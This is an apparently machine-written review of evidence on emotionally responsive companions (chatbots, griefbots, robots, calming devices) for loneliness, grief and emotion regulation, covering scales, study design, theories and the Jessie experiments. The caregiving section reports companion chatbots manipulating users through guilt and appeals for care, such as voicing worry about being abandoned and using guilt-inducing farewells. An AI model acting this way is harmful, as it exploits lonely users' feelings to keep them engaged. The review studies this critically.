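# Emotionally responsive companion technologies for grief, loneliness and emotion regulation: the evidence on their effects

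## The devices, the needs they address and how effects are measured

An affective companion is a device or program designed to respond to a person's emotional state and to comfort them, calm them or keep them company. Examples include chatbots that act as a friend or partner, simulations of the dead, robots for care homes, soft toys with sensors inside, and games that a player controls by breathing. People turn to them when they are lonely, bereaved or upset. Psychologists, clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have studied whether these products help, and whether some users become dependent, withdraw from other people or suffer emotional harm. The findings often seem to conflict, and much of the conflict comes from differences in participants, study length and what the companion was compared with.

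### Five families of device

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika is the best-known example. Its users name it, choose its gender and give it a role, such as friend, brother or husband. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such apps from assistants like Siri or ChatGPT because companions exist to offer emotional interaction. A companion may start a conversation by asking how the user feels. The boundary is loose in practice, since people also confide in general assistants.

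A griefbot simulates a particular dead person. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) describes Project December, a text service that lets users set up a personality modelled on a real person, living or dead. Developers can also build a griefbot from someone's private messages, or from answers the person recorded before dying.

Social robots are physical devices that provide company or support through speech, movement or touch. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, moves and cries in response to stroking and sound, and care homes use it with people who have dementia. Purrble is a simpler device, a plush toy with a racing "heartbeat" that slows to a purr as its owner strokes it. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, class Purrble as a robot too, so the distinction between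 toys and robots is partly a matter of convenience.

Calming games and breathing devices work on the body more directly. In the virtual reality game DEEP, a belt senses the player's breathing, and slow, deep breaths move the player through an underwater world. Other devices tap out a heartbeat against the skin. *Digital Emotion Regulation on Social Media* (2023) describes these as nudging the body towards a calmer state without deliberate effort from the wearer.

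### From ELIZA to language models

Histories of these technologies usually start with ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Although ELIZA had no model of what the words meant, people confided in it, which troubled Weizenbaum for years.

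The Tamagotchi, a keyring-sized digital pet that the Japanese company Bandai launched in 1996, made the user the caregiver. The owner had to feed and clean it or it would "die", and many children grew attached to it for that reason. A year later, Rosalind Picard of MIT published *Affective Computing*, the book that gave its name to research on machines that recognise, express or influence emotion. The engineer Takanori Shibata began developing Paro in Japan in 1993, and it went on sale there in the mid-2000s.

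Chatbots improved slowly. Cleverbot, which De Freitas and colleagues count among the longest-standing companion apps, dates from 2008, and Replika from 2017. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died, so companion chatbots and griefbots share an origin. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce plausible continuations, then enabled chatbots to reply sensibly to almost anything. Results from older chatbots may therefore not apply to newer ones. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found a less capable chatbot more predictable and less enjoyable over time.

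### Loneliness, grief and empathy

Loneliness is the distressing gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025) separates it from social isolation, which is an objective lack of contacts. Either can occur without the other. The document also distinguishes emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment such as a partner or best friend, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. A chatbot might plausibly ease emotional loneliness but not social loneliness, and a single total score could hide the difference.

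Grief is the response to losing someone or something of personal value, most often through a death. It is painful and usually eases without treatment. Prolonged grief disorder is the diagnosis for the minority whose grief does not ease. Under the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, the death must have occurred at least a year ago for adults, or six months ago for children and adolescents. The person must long intensely for the one who died or be unable to stop thinking about them. They must also have had at least three of eight other symptoms nearly every day for the past month, including disbelief about the death, avoidance of reminders, emotional numbness and a feeling that part of oneself has died. The grief must disrupt daily life or cause marked distress, and last longer than expected in the person's culture or religion. An estimated 4% to 15%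 of bereaved adults meet this description. Studies of griefbot users in the first months after a death therefore examine ordinary grief, even when that grief is severe.

Empathy means understanding another person's feelings and, by many definitions, sharing them. De Freitas and colleagues hold that companion apps cannot feel anything but can generate language that seems empathetic. They connect this with feeling heard, the sense that another has understood one's thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. Users can report whether they feel heard, so researchers can measure it without determining what happens inside the app.

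### Emotion regulation and the process model

Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, defines the term as the processes by which people influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they experience and express them. It covers strengthening a feeling as well as damping one, and much of it happens without conscious intent. James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford, sorts the many ways of doing it by the moment at which each acts on the developing emotion. An exam illustrates the five points:

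1. Situation selection: the night before, a student has dinner with a funny friend and skips the study session full of nervous classmates.
2. Situation modification: the friend asks about the exam, and the student says they would rather talk about something else.
3. Attentional deployment: the talk turns upsetting anyway, so the student counts ceiling tiles.
4. Cognitive change: the student thinks "it's only a test" and stops treating it as a verdict on their worth.
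5. Response modulation: after failing, the student hides their embarrassment. Slow breathing to settle a pounding heart would belong here too.

McRae and Gross (2020) later placed these families of strategies within a longer sequence in *Emotion Regulation*, in which a person notices a need to regulate, picks a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it worked. A device could help with any of these steps, and could also notice the need and choose the strategy for its owner. Psychologists call it co-regulation when another person or agent helps someone regulate their emotions. *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation* (2026) extends that idea to machines, which might be most useful where human support is scarce.

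The effect of an emotion regulation strategy seems to depend on when it acts in the emotional process. Gross showed volunteers a film of an arm amputation and asked some to think about it in a way that kept them from feeling anything, some to hide their reactions, and the rest simply to watch. Those who reinterpreted the film felt less disgust. Those who hid their reactions looked calmer but felt just as disgusted as those who simply watched, and their bodies showed more signs of stress. An observer judging only by faces would have counted both strategies as successes, which is a reason for caution when staff or relatives report that a device has made someone calm.

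The model dominates research on calming technology. *From Regulation to Support* (2025) grants that it has been productive but argues that designers should look beyond Western psychology, for instance to how spiritual practices help people cope.

### Questionnaires, and what a few points mean

Most of the evidence rests on people's own ratings of statements about themselves. The table gives the scales that recur most often.

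| Questionnaire | What it measures | Rated items | Range of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, Version 3 | loneliness | 20 | 20–80 |
| Three-Item Loneliness Scale | loneliness | 3 | 3–9 |
| DERS-8 | difficulty regulating emotions | 8 | 8–40 |
| PG-13-R | prolonged grief symptoms | 10 | 10–50 |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | reliance on chatbots | 8 | 8–56 |

A higher score is worse on all of these scales. Some researchers report the average answer instead of the total, which makes changes look smaller. On an eight-item scale, a fall of 0.1 in the average is a fall of 0.8 in the total.

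The UCLA scale is reliable in the technical sense. Daniel Russell reported in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) that answers to its items are consistent with one another (coefficient alpha was between 0.89 and 0.94, out of a maximum of 1) and that people's scores a year apart correlate at 0.73. Neither figure establishes whether the scale detects real change in one person. The UK government's researchers looked for evidence on this and found no basis in the academic literature for ranking loneliness scales by how well they detect such change. There is also no agreed score at which a person counts as very lonely. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older people in Mexico City, cites bands in which "high" loneliness begins at 65, while *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* treats any score above 43 as high.

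The reliable change index is one way to check whether a change in an individual's score exceeds the noise in the questionnaire. The threshold is 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − alpha)), where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For a nine-item version of the UCLA scale, which runs from 9 to 36, *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* puts the threshold at 2.7 to 2.9 points. For DERS-8, which has items such as "When I'm upset, I have difficulty getting work done", the figures from Williams and colleagues (an SD of roughly 4.7 at the outset and an alpha of 0.87) imply a threshold of nearly 5. They found a 3-point difference between two groups for Purrble, which is smaller than the change that would count as reliable in a single person. The group difference can still be a real average benefit, because noise largely cancels out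 across many people. The formula doesn't show whether anyone would notice 3 points in daily life.

Scores on the grief scale, the PG-13-R, are more firmly tied to a diagnosis. The scale asks about ten symptoms, each rated from 1 to 5. Prigerson, Boelen and colleagues, in *Validation of the new DSM-5-TR criteria for prolonged grief disorder*, tested it on 672 bereaved people in three countries. A total of 30 or more agreed well with the diagnostic symptom criterion. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

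Scales for dependence and problematic use are newer and less settled, and they differ in what they cover. Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for comfort, with distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use is use that is hard to control or that interferes with the rest of life. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, ask 20 questions about loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, use to change one's mood, and harm to other parts of life. The eight-item scale in the table covers reliance for information and everyday decisions as well as for emotional support, so a student who relies on a chatbot for coursework could score fairly high without any attachment to it. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* therefore treats scores on this scale as degrees of reliance, not as evidence of addiction. *Artificial Intelligence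 Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the scale has no clinical cut-off. Enjoying a companion or being fond of it is also different from depending on it, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* says explicitly.

Averages on these scales also tend to be close to the minimum. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence in 981 people after a week with ChatGPT and found a mean of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A small rise in that mean could mean that everyone's score rose slightly or that a few people's scores rose a great deal.

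### One invented study, run several ways

Suppose Dana has moved to a new city, scores 54 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and joins a study of a companion chatbot. She talks to it every evening for four weeks and then scores 48. The average score across all 100 participants falls from 52 to 47.

That 5-point fall is a within-group change, and the chatbot may not explain all of it. Dana also joined a choir in the second week. People tend to sign up for studies when they feel worst, so some of them would have improved anyway. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly over four weeks, but every participant in their study used a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the fall.

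Now suppose the researchers randomly assign 200 people to either the chatbot or a waiting list. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in things nobody thought to measure, such as willingness to join a choir. If the chatbot group's average score again falls by 5 points and the waiting group's falls by 3, the chatbot's effect is 2 points.

However, people on a waiting list know they are missing out, and those with the chatbot may expect to feel better. An active control deals with part of this by giving the comparison group another activity. If that group writes a diary each evening and its score falls by 4 points, only 1 point can be attributed to the chatbot's particular features. The same product now has an apparent effect of 5, 2 or 1 points, depending on the comparison. De Freitas and colleagues used several comparisons in a single experiment, including doing nothing,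 watching videos and talking to a person. Williams and colleagues had no dummy version of Purrble and say they cannot separate the effect of its responsiveness from that of its novelty or the comfort of holding any soft object.

To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised effect size. With a standard deviation of 10, the effect sizes in Dana's three studies are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same difference between groups gives a larger effect size when the participants are very similar, because the standard deviation is smaller.

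Selection can also limit whom a study's results apply to. If Dana answered an advertisement with a picture of the chatbot on it, she probably liked chatbots already, and people who dislike them never entered the study. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the result may hold only for the kind of person who volunteers. Williams and colleagues raise this concern about their own trial, which they advertised with images of Purrble.

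Finally, a survey may find that the heaviest chatbot users are the loneliest. The chatbot may have reduced their contact with friends. Or, as with Dana, the loneliness may have come first and led them to the chatbot, which is reverse causation. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier use went with smaller social networks, but could not determine which led to which. A randomised trial can have the same problem. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute daily minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. The link they found between longer use and greater loneliness is therefore the same kind of evidence as a survey finding.

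### Interviews, surveys, app records and case reports

Trials give the best evidence that a companion caused a change, but most are short and they often exclude the people in most distress. Other methods can cover some of what trials miss, with less certainty about causes. Xygkou and colleagues spent about an hour interviewing each of ten mourners who had used chatbots, and learned things a questionnaire would have missed, such as the different roles people gave the program. Nine of the ten were men, and all came from social media and online forums. Interviews like these can show that an experience occurs and what it means to the person who has it, but not how common it is.

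Surveys can measure experiences and show which ones are correlated, but they are subject to selection bias and reverse causation. App records do not depend on users remembering their experiences or admitting them to a researcher. De Freitas and colleagues searched real Cleverbot conversations for expressions of loneliness. They point out that many lonely users never mention being lonely, so such counts are probably too low. Chat logs also do not record what happened after the user closed the app.

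Case reports from doctors, journalists or court filings describe one person in detail, often after something has gone badly wrong. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of event can happen. It doesn't show how common the event is, because nobody has counted the users to whom it didn't happen. It also rarely establishes whether the companion caused the harm or the person was already in crisis and happened to be using one. For rare and severe harms, case reports may still be the best evidence available, since a trial with a few hundred volunteers would probably include no instances.

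## Theories of how a responsive device could comfort or harm

The process model explains how a breathing game or a purring toy might calm someone. It is less useful for a companion that someone talks to for months, because the user may come to feel understood by it, attached to it or responsible for it. Researchers have mostly explained these effects with theories about relationships between people. The theories predict different benefits and harms, and some of their predictions contradict each other.

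### Feeling heard

Lonely people often feel that they lack support. De Freitas and colleagues reason that when a user describes a problem and the companion replies promptly, keeps to the subject and sounds caring, the user feels understood. This would weaken the sense of lacking support and so reduce loneliness. Human contact can have a similar effect. In one programme they cite, trained callers phoned participants for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and the participants' loneliness fell over four weeks.

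*Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) divides the experience into five parts: attention, empathy, respect, the speaker's freedom to say what they want, and a shared understanding between the two people. Feeling heard comes from a particular conversation, whereas perceived responsiveness is a general belief that someone close understands and supports one's needs. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, make someone feel heard in a first session, before any relationship exists. When Roos and colleagues surveyed 194 Dutch adults and then 1,000 Americans, the five parts behaved as a single feeling, and their eight-item scale gives one score. That score can't show whether a chatbot is good at seeming attentive but poor at reaching a shared understanding.

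The main alternative to the theory that chatbots relieve loneliness by making users feel heard is that they do so by being competent. A chatbot that answers quickly, remembers the context and varies its replies may be pleasant company whether or not it seems to care. De Freitas and colleagues expected feeling heard to matter more, and their experiment with warmer and more neutral chatbots supported this. It would count against the feeling-heard theory if an equally competent but cold chatbot relieved loneliness just as well, or if users felt more heard but stayed just as lonely.

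Relieving loneliness could also do harm. Loneliness motivates people to look for company, so a companion device that relieves the feeling might also remove that motivation.

### Attachment

Attachment requires a particular figure, whereas someone can feel heard by a stranger. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, stress or danger activates an innate system that leads the child to seek out the caregiver, and the system settles once the child feels safe. Later researchers extended the theory to adult partners, pets and objects.

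De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's relationships with companions are attachments too, because users show all four of the established markers:

- Seeking closeness: some users keep the app open while they work or talk to it before bed. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.
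- Distress at separation: Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and less only than a pet.
- Safe haven, or comfort in moments of distress: in a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% said they used companions for emotional or mental health support.
- Secure base, or the confidence to explore because support is there to return to: students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who did not have the app.

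De Freitas accepts that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. He calls companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part, such as the constant availability of a treasured object and a friend's ability to answer. The theory therefore predicts comfort and confidence while the companion is reliable, grief when an update changes its personality, and perhaps anxious clinging if such changes keep happening.

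Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, apply a stricter test. They follow the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond. An affectional bond is lasting, emotionally important and directed at one particular figure, whom the person wants to stay close to and is distressed to be separated from. It is an attachment only if the person also seeks security from that figure and uses it as a base for exploring. By this standard, they class the distress of users whose companion changed or disappeared as evidence of an "affectional tie". Nobody had offered those users a comparable companion or tested whether they turned to their own under stress.

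The proposed experiment would give people an insoluble puzzle to work on with their own companion present, with an identical but unfamiliar one, or with none. If the companion is a secure base, people should persist longer with their own. If the unfamiliar copy helps just as much, attachment does not explain the benefit, and general encouragement probably does. The test is easier to interpret for robots than for chatbots, because a copy of a chatbot with all the same memories might be the same companion. The particular robot evidently mattered to some owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, who paid outside repairers to keep their own dog running when they could have bought a newer one. For now, the evidence that users form strong bonds is better than the evidence that these bonds are attachments in Ainsworth's sense.

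### The urge to give care

People also have a caregiving system, which motivates them to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas claims that companions can activate this system by appearing to need something. The user then feels responsible for the companion, so leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need them.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with companion chatbots as young adults. One of them told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved. He asked what was making it concerned, and the conversation shifted from his complaint to the chatbot's apparent feelings. Another participant said she had to swear over and over that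 she loved her companion.

If this account is right, a companion's appeals for care should work better when researchers strengthen users' attachment to it, for instance by personalising it. Guilt and feelings of responsibility should also help explain why some users withdraw from people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek. The account would fail if these feelings explained nothing extra, or if appeals kept new users talking as long as devoted ones. Guilt-inducing farewells already prolong conversations in a general sample of the public, so they don't seem to depend on a strong existing bond.

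The sense of duty can last well beyond a single conversation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. As one remedy, the paper suggests giving companions a happy ending like that of some Tamagotchi digital pets, which grow up, find a partner and leave without dying if their owner looks after them well. Such an ending might make it easier for the user to stop.

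### Replacing people or preparing for them

Researchers first proposed the social displacement hypothesis for the internet, before companion chatbots. *Social media use and social connectedness among adolescents in the United Kingdom* describes two versions of it. In the first, time online may replace time spent with others, and in the second, weak online ties may replace strong ties with family and friends.

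The simplest way a companion could harm relationships is by taking up time that users could spend with friends. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with romantic companions, suggests that the ordinary demands of human relationships may also gradually come to feel like a burden, because a companion is always available and requires few compromises. One participant said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. De Freitas adds that users may divert care as well as time away from other people.

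Chatbots might displace human contact even when people don't use them as companions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague loses a little social contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also considers the opposite possibility, that faster work frees time for friends. Its experiment favours displacement, since people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who gave them up for a day. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with people in person, although its survey could not establish which caused which.

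The rival idea is that a companion prepares people for human contact. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* distinguishes two ways in which behaviour towards a chatbot might affect behaviour towards people. In "relief", doing something with the chatbot makes a person do less of it with people, while in "practice" it makes them do more. For anger, relief is the welcome outcome, because someone who rants at a chatbot may be calmer with their family, whereas practice could make them ruder. For confiding, practice is the welcome outcome, because it would make opening up to friends easier, whereas relief would mean telling friends less, which is displacement.

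In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) propose that users who see a chatbot as having human-like experiences apply to it the mental habits they use with people, and that those habits then affect their other relationships. The effect should therefore be larger in users who see the chatbot as more human.

A companion could also serve as a bridge, which is slightly different from practice. It supports someone through a bad period until they can return to fuller human relationships. *Digital Companionship* (2025) uses the phrase "transitional bridges", and nearly all the Replika users in that study said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. Many nevertheless expected to keep the companion, which sounds more like a permanent supplement than a bridge. One woman did not know what she would choose if a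 future partner made her pick between them.

A long randomised trial could test these ideas against each other. If displacement is right, companion users will see less of other people than a comparison group does. If chatting merely replaces television, they won't. If practice or bridging is right, they will have more human contact, or at least better conversations. An average effect of zero would be harder to interpret, because some users could have withdrawn while others gained confidence. This could have happened in Guingrich and Graziano's study, which found no overall difference in social health between people who used Replika for 21 days and people who played word games. The result is still evidence against a large, quick effect in either direction.

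### Dependence that begins with ordinary tasks

Attachment theory starts with someone in distress who wants comfort. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, think that reliance on AI often starts with something more mundane:

1. Someone asks a general assistant to help with a tense email to a colleague.
2. While explaining the problem, they mention how angry they are.
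3. The reply is sympathetic, and better than they expected.
4. They raise their opinion of what AI can offer and bring it the next problem sooner.
5. Friends, who may be busy or asleep, begin to seem like more trouble by comparison.

Decision researchers use the term "path dependence" to mean that earlier choices influence later ones. Path dependence predicts growing reliance on a responsive device even among people who were not lonely and never wanted a companion.

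The main evidence comes from the four-week ChatGPT study in which Fang and colleagues asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics.

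These results support the last two steps better than the first three. Preferences moved most among people whom the researchers had told to talk about personal matters, so these people had not stumbled into emotional conversations. The non-personal group, which was probably closest to everyday task use, showed almost no effect. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a stated preference may not match what people do. Chat records from people who began with practical tasks would be a better test. If those who came to rely on AI for comfort had mostly sought comfort from the start, the idea that people stumble into dependence would be much less plausible.

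### Grief: keeping a bond and rebuilding a life

Grief adds a difficulty, because the lost relationship can't resume. The theory of continuing bonds holds that mourners need not sever it and can keep a lasting inner bond with the person who has died. They do so by looking at photographs, visiting a grave, sensing the person's presence or talking to them in imagination. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists benefits of these bonds, including the chance to say goodbye and settle unfinished business. Many mourners hide such bonds because they fear others will think them unwell.

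A griefbot could give mourners a way to express their bond with the dead person. *Remember You* (2026) describes a woman who had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and who felt forgiven after talking to a simulation of her grandmother. But the bond also has to change, since the mourner must accept that the physical relationship is over. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* warns of a "pseudo-bond", in which the user starts to trust that the griefbot is the dead person. The theory therefore predicts that a griefbot will be beneficial if it helps the relationship change and harmful if it preserves the relationship as it was. This prediction would be wrong if mourners who treated the griefbot as the living person adapted just as well as other mourners.

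The dual process model, by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, describes grieving as moving back and forth between two kinds of activity, with periods of rest from both. Loss-oriented activity means facing the death, for example by yearning, remembering and crying. Restoration-oriented activity means rebuilding life by learning new skills, forming relationships and taking on new roles. Getting stuck in either kind of activity raises the risk of prolonged grief disorder.

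The same griefbot could help or hinder a person both in facing a loss and in rebuilding their life afterwards. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* discusses an imagined user, Stella, who talks every night to a simulation of her late grandmother. If the conversations let her cry and say what she never said, they help her face the loss. If she describes a new job and gets encouragement, they may help her rebuild. They could also let her avoid the loss, because her grandmother still seems to answer every night, or take up evenings when she might have made new friends. Counting her sessions would not show which of these effects the griefbot was having.

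Taking part in online services can keep some people focused on their loss. *Afterglow* (2026) describes this pattern in interviews with members of online pet-loss groups, and the interviewers called it "compulsory grief". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who had lost a chatbot and kept trying to restore it, even when they knew it was futile.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a therapist could guide the movement. In the established "empty chair" exercise, a mourner speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, and then answers for them. A griefbot would supply the answers instead, which might make the exercise more vivid but also less predictable. The therapist could then gradually reduce the sessions as a "soft goodbye", though nobody has yet shown that this approach works.

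The dual process model is hard to refute after the fact, because it doesn't specify how often a mourner should switch. A fair test would record the switching as it happens and measure grief later. If mourners who rarely switched recovered as well as those who switched often, the model would be wrong that switching helps people recover.

| Theory | Predicted benefit | Predicted harm | Study that could test it |
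|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | less loneliness after a conversation | weaker urge to seek people | experiment with warm and cold chatbots of equal competence |
| Attachment | comfort under stress, confidence to explore | grief or anxiety when the companion changes | stressful task with one's own companion, an unfamiliar copy or none |
| Caregiving | none proposed | guilt at leaving, care diverted from people | experiment that varies both attachment and appeals for care |
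| Social displacement | none proposed | less contact with people | long randomised trial that records time with others |
| Practice or bridge | easier and more frequent human contact | bad habits carried over to people | long randomised trial that also observes conversations with people |
| Path dependence | support when nobody else is available | growing preference for AI over people | chat records over time from people who began with tasks |
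| Continuing bonds | a chance to say goodbye or resolve guilt | a bond that never adjusts to the death | trial comparing a griefbot with writing letters to the dead |
| Dual process model | help with facing the loss or rebuilding | getting stuck on one side | daily diaries, with grief measured months later |

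## Short experiments on loneliness and feeling heard

On average, people feel slightly less lonely immediately after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot. The main evidence comes from five studies by De Freitas and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. They built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-3 for the earliest experiment and on GPT-4 for later ones, both of which are now old models. The researchers recruited adults online in the United States, most of whom were not especially lonely. Participants answered the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, scored up to 100. The detailed figures are in the 2024 working paper, which numbers each study one higher than the journal does because it begins with an extra study of Cleverbot conversations.

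Study 1 was an analysis of app reviews, not an experiment. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from those who didn't. Some people evidently use Replika to feel less lonely and are pleased with it, but those who stayed just as lonely may have deleted it without writing a review.

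### One session against a person, YouTube or nothing

In Study 2, in April 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 601 people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, some with another participant, and some with Jessie after being told they would be talking to a person. The rest used YouTube as they liked or sat alone without a device.

| 15-minute activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
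|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Jessie, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

In an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, De Freitas said loneliness fell by 20 "percentage points" with the chatbot and 19 with the human partner. Those numbers are percentages of the starting scores. Each fall is about 7 points on the loneliness scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

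Jessie clearly did better than sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone, but that is a weak comparison. The other comparisons are less certain because the groups were small. The working paper's figures are consistent with either Jessie or the human partner being better by about 6 points, so their similar averages don't show that the two are equivalent. The human partner was also another paid participant, with no instructions to be kind. Jessie's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

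The analysis excluded about half of the original 601 participants because they failed a comprehension check, mostly by misunderstanding a question about the order of the survey. The results were similar with them included. Only 37% of those told that Jessie was human believed it, and the analysis excluded the rest. Those who believed it may differ from those who didn't, so comparisons with that row of the table are no longer fully randomised.

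### Do people underestimate the relief?

Before the session, participants also predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel afterwards. On a combined score where lower is better, those about to talk to Jessie predicted 43.6 and later reported 34.5. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much a companion will help, and someone who expects no benefit may never try one.

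But people underestimated how much YouTube would reduce their loneliness by almost as much (they predicted 45.1 and reported 36.8). Those who thought Jessie was human underestimated the benefit even more (37.7 and 25.6), so low expectations of AI can't be the whole explanation. Only the groups who met a real person or did nothing predicted their loneliness fairly accurately.

The gap was smaller a year later. In Study 3, 246 people who imagined a week of daily chats predicted an average fall of 4.4 points per session, while people who had the chats averaged a fall of 5.9. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days and counted every daily rating as a separate observation. The difference was not reliable in a model that accounted for repeated ratings from the same person (p = 0.17). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised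 expectations by then.

### Daily relief that does not build up

Study 3 ran for a week in April 2024. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. By then Jessie could remember details from earlier conversations. The main analysis covered the 314 Jessie users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

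Loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 in an average session. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly steady after that. Users who had just finished a session were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group, a difference that was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

The relief doesn't seem to have built up from one session to the next. After a session, Jessie's users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the controls, who had no chatbot. That is nearly the same as the 5.9 points their loneliness fell during the session, so the two groups must have been about equally lonely beforehand. Dana, the invented participant from earlier, might score 37 before her evening chat, 31 after it, and about 37 again the next evening. De Freitas now calls the effect "acute rather than durable relief". Loneliness did fall over the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day among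 Jessie's users and 1.4 among the controls.

The study had no active control, so it can't distinguish the effects of Jessie itself from those of any pleasant daily routine. More Jessie users than controls dropped out (23% against 14%), but the results barely changed when the researchers included the dropouts.

According to a seminar report on the work by De Freitas and colleagues, lonelier people benefited more. This is plausible, but people who happen to score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score lower on the next whatever they do in between, so the claim needs a comparison with equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

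A week-long experiment can show that the relief recurs and isn't just the novelty of a first session, but it is too short to show whether users become dependent, see less of their friends or lose interest. A chatbot's good result against a stranger in one session also doesn't establish how the two compare over time. In the two-week trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only texting with a human peer lowered loneliness.

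### Does feeling heard explain it?

Study 4 was larger and had better comparison groups. In May 2024, 1,381 people each spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. The researchers told the first, Jessie, to be caring and friendly. The second, an assistant, could discuss any topic but kept its replies formal, brief and unemotional. The third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

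Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by a negligible 0.5 with the limited bot. Jessie's advantage was therefore 6.6 points over the assistant and 9.2 over the limited bot. The working paper reports these as effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.50, calculated by dividing each difference by the spread in how much people's loneliness changed. Dividing by the spread in loneliness itself, which is more usual, would make the larger effect size about 0.3.

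People also felt far more heard by Jessie. On a 100-point scale with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", the averages were 70.6 for Jessie, 24.9 for the assistant and 11.5 for the limited bot. To estimate how much of the relief came from feeling heard, the researchers used mediation analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. People felt 45.8 points more heard by Jessie than by the assistant.
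2. Among people who used the same chatbot and rated its performance equally, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points more relief.
3. Multiplying the two gives 6.1 points, which is nearly all of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage.

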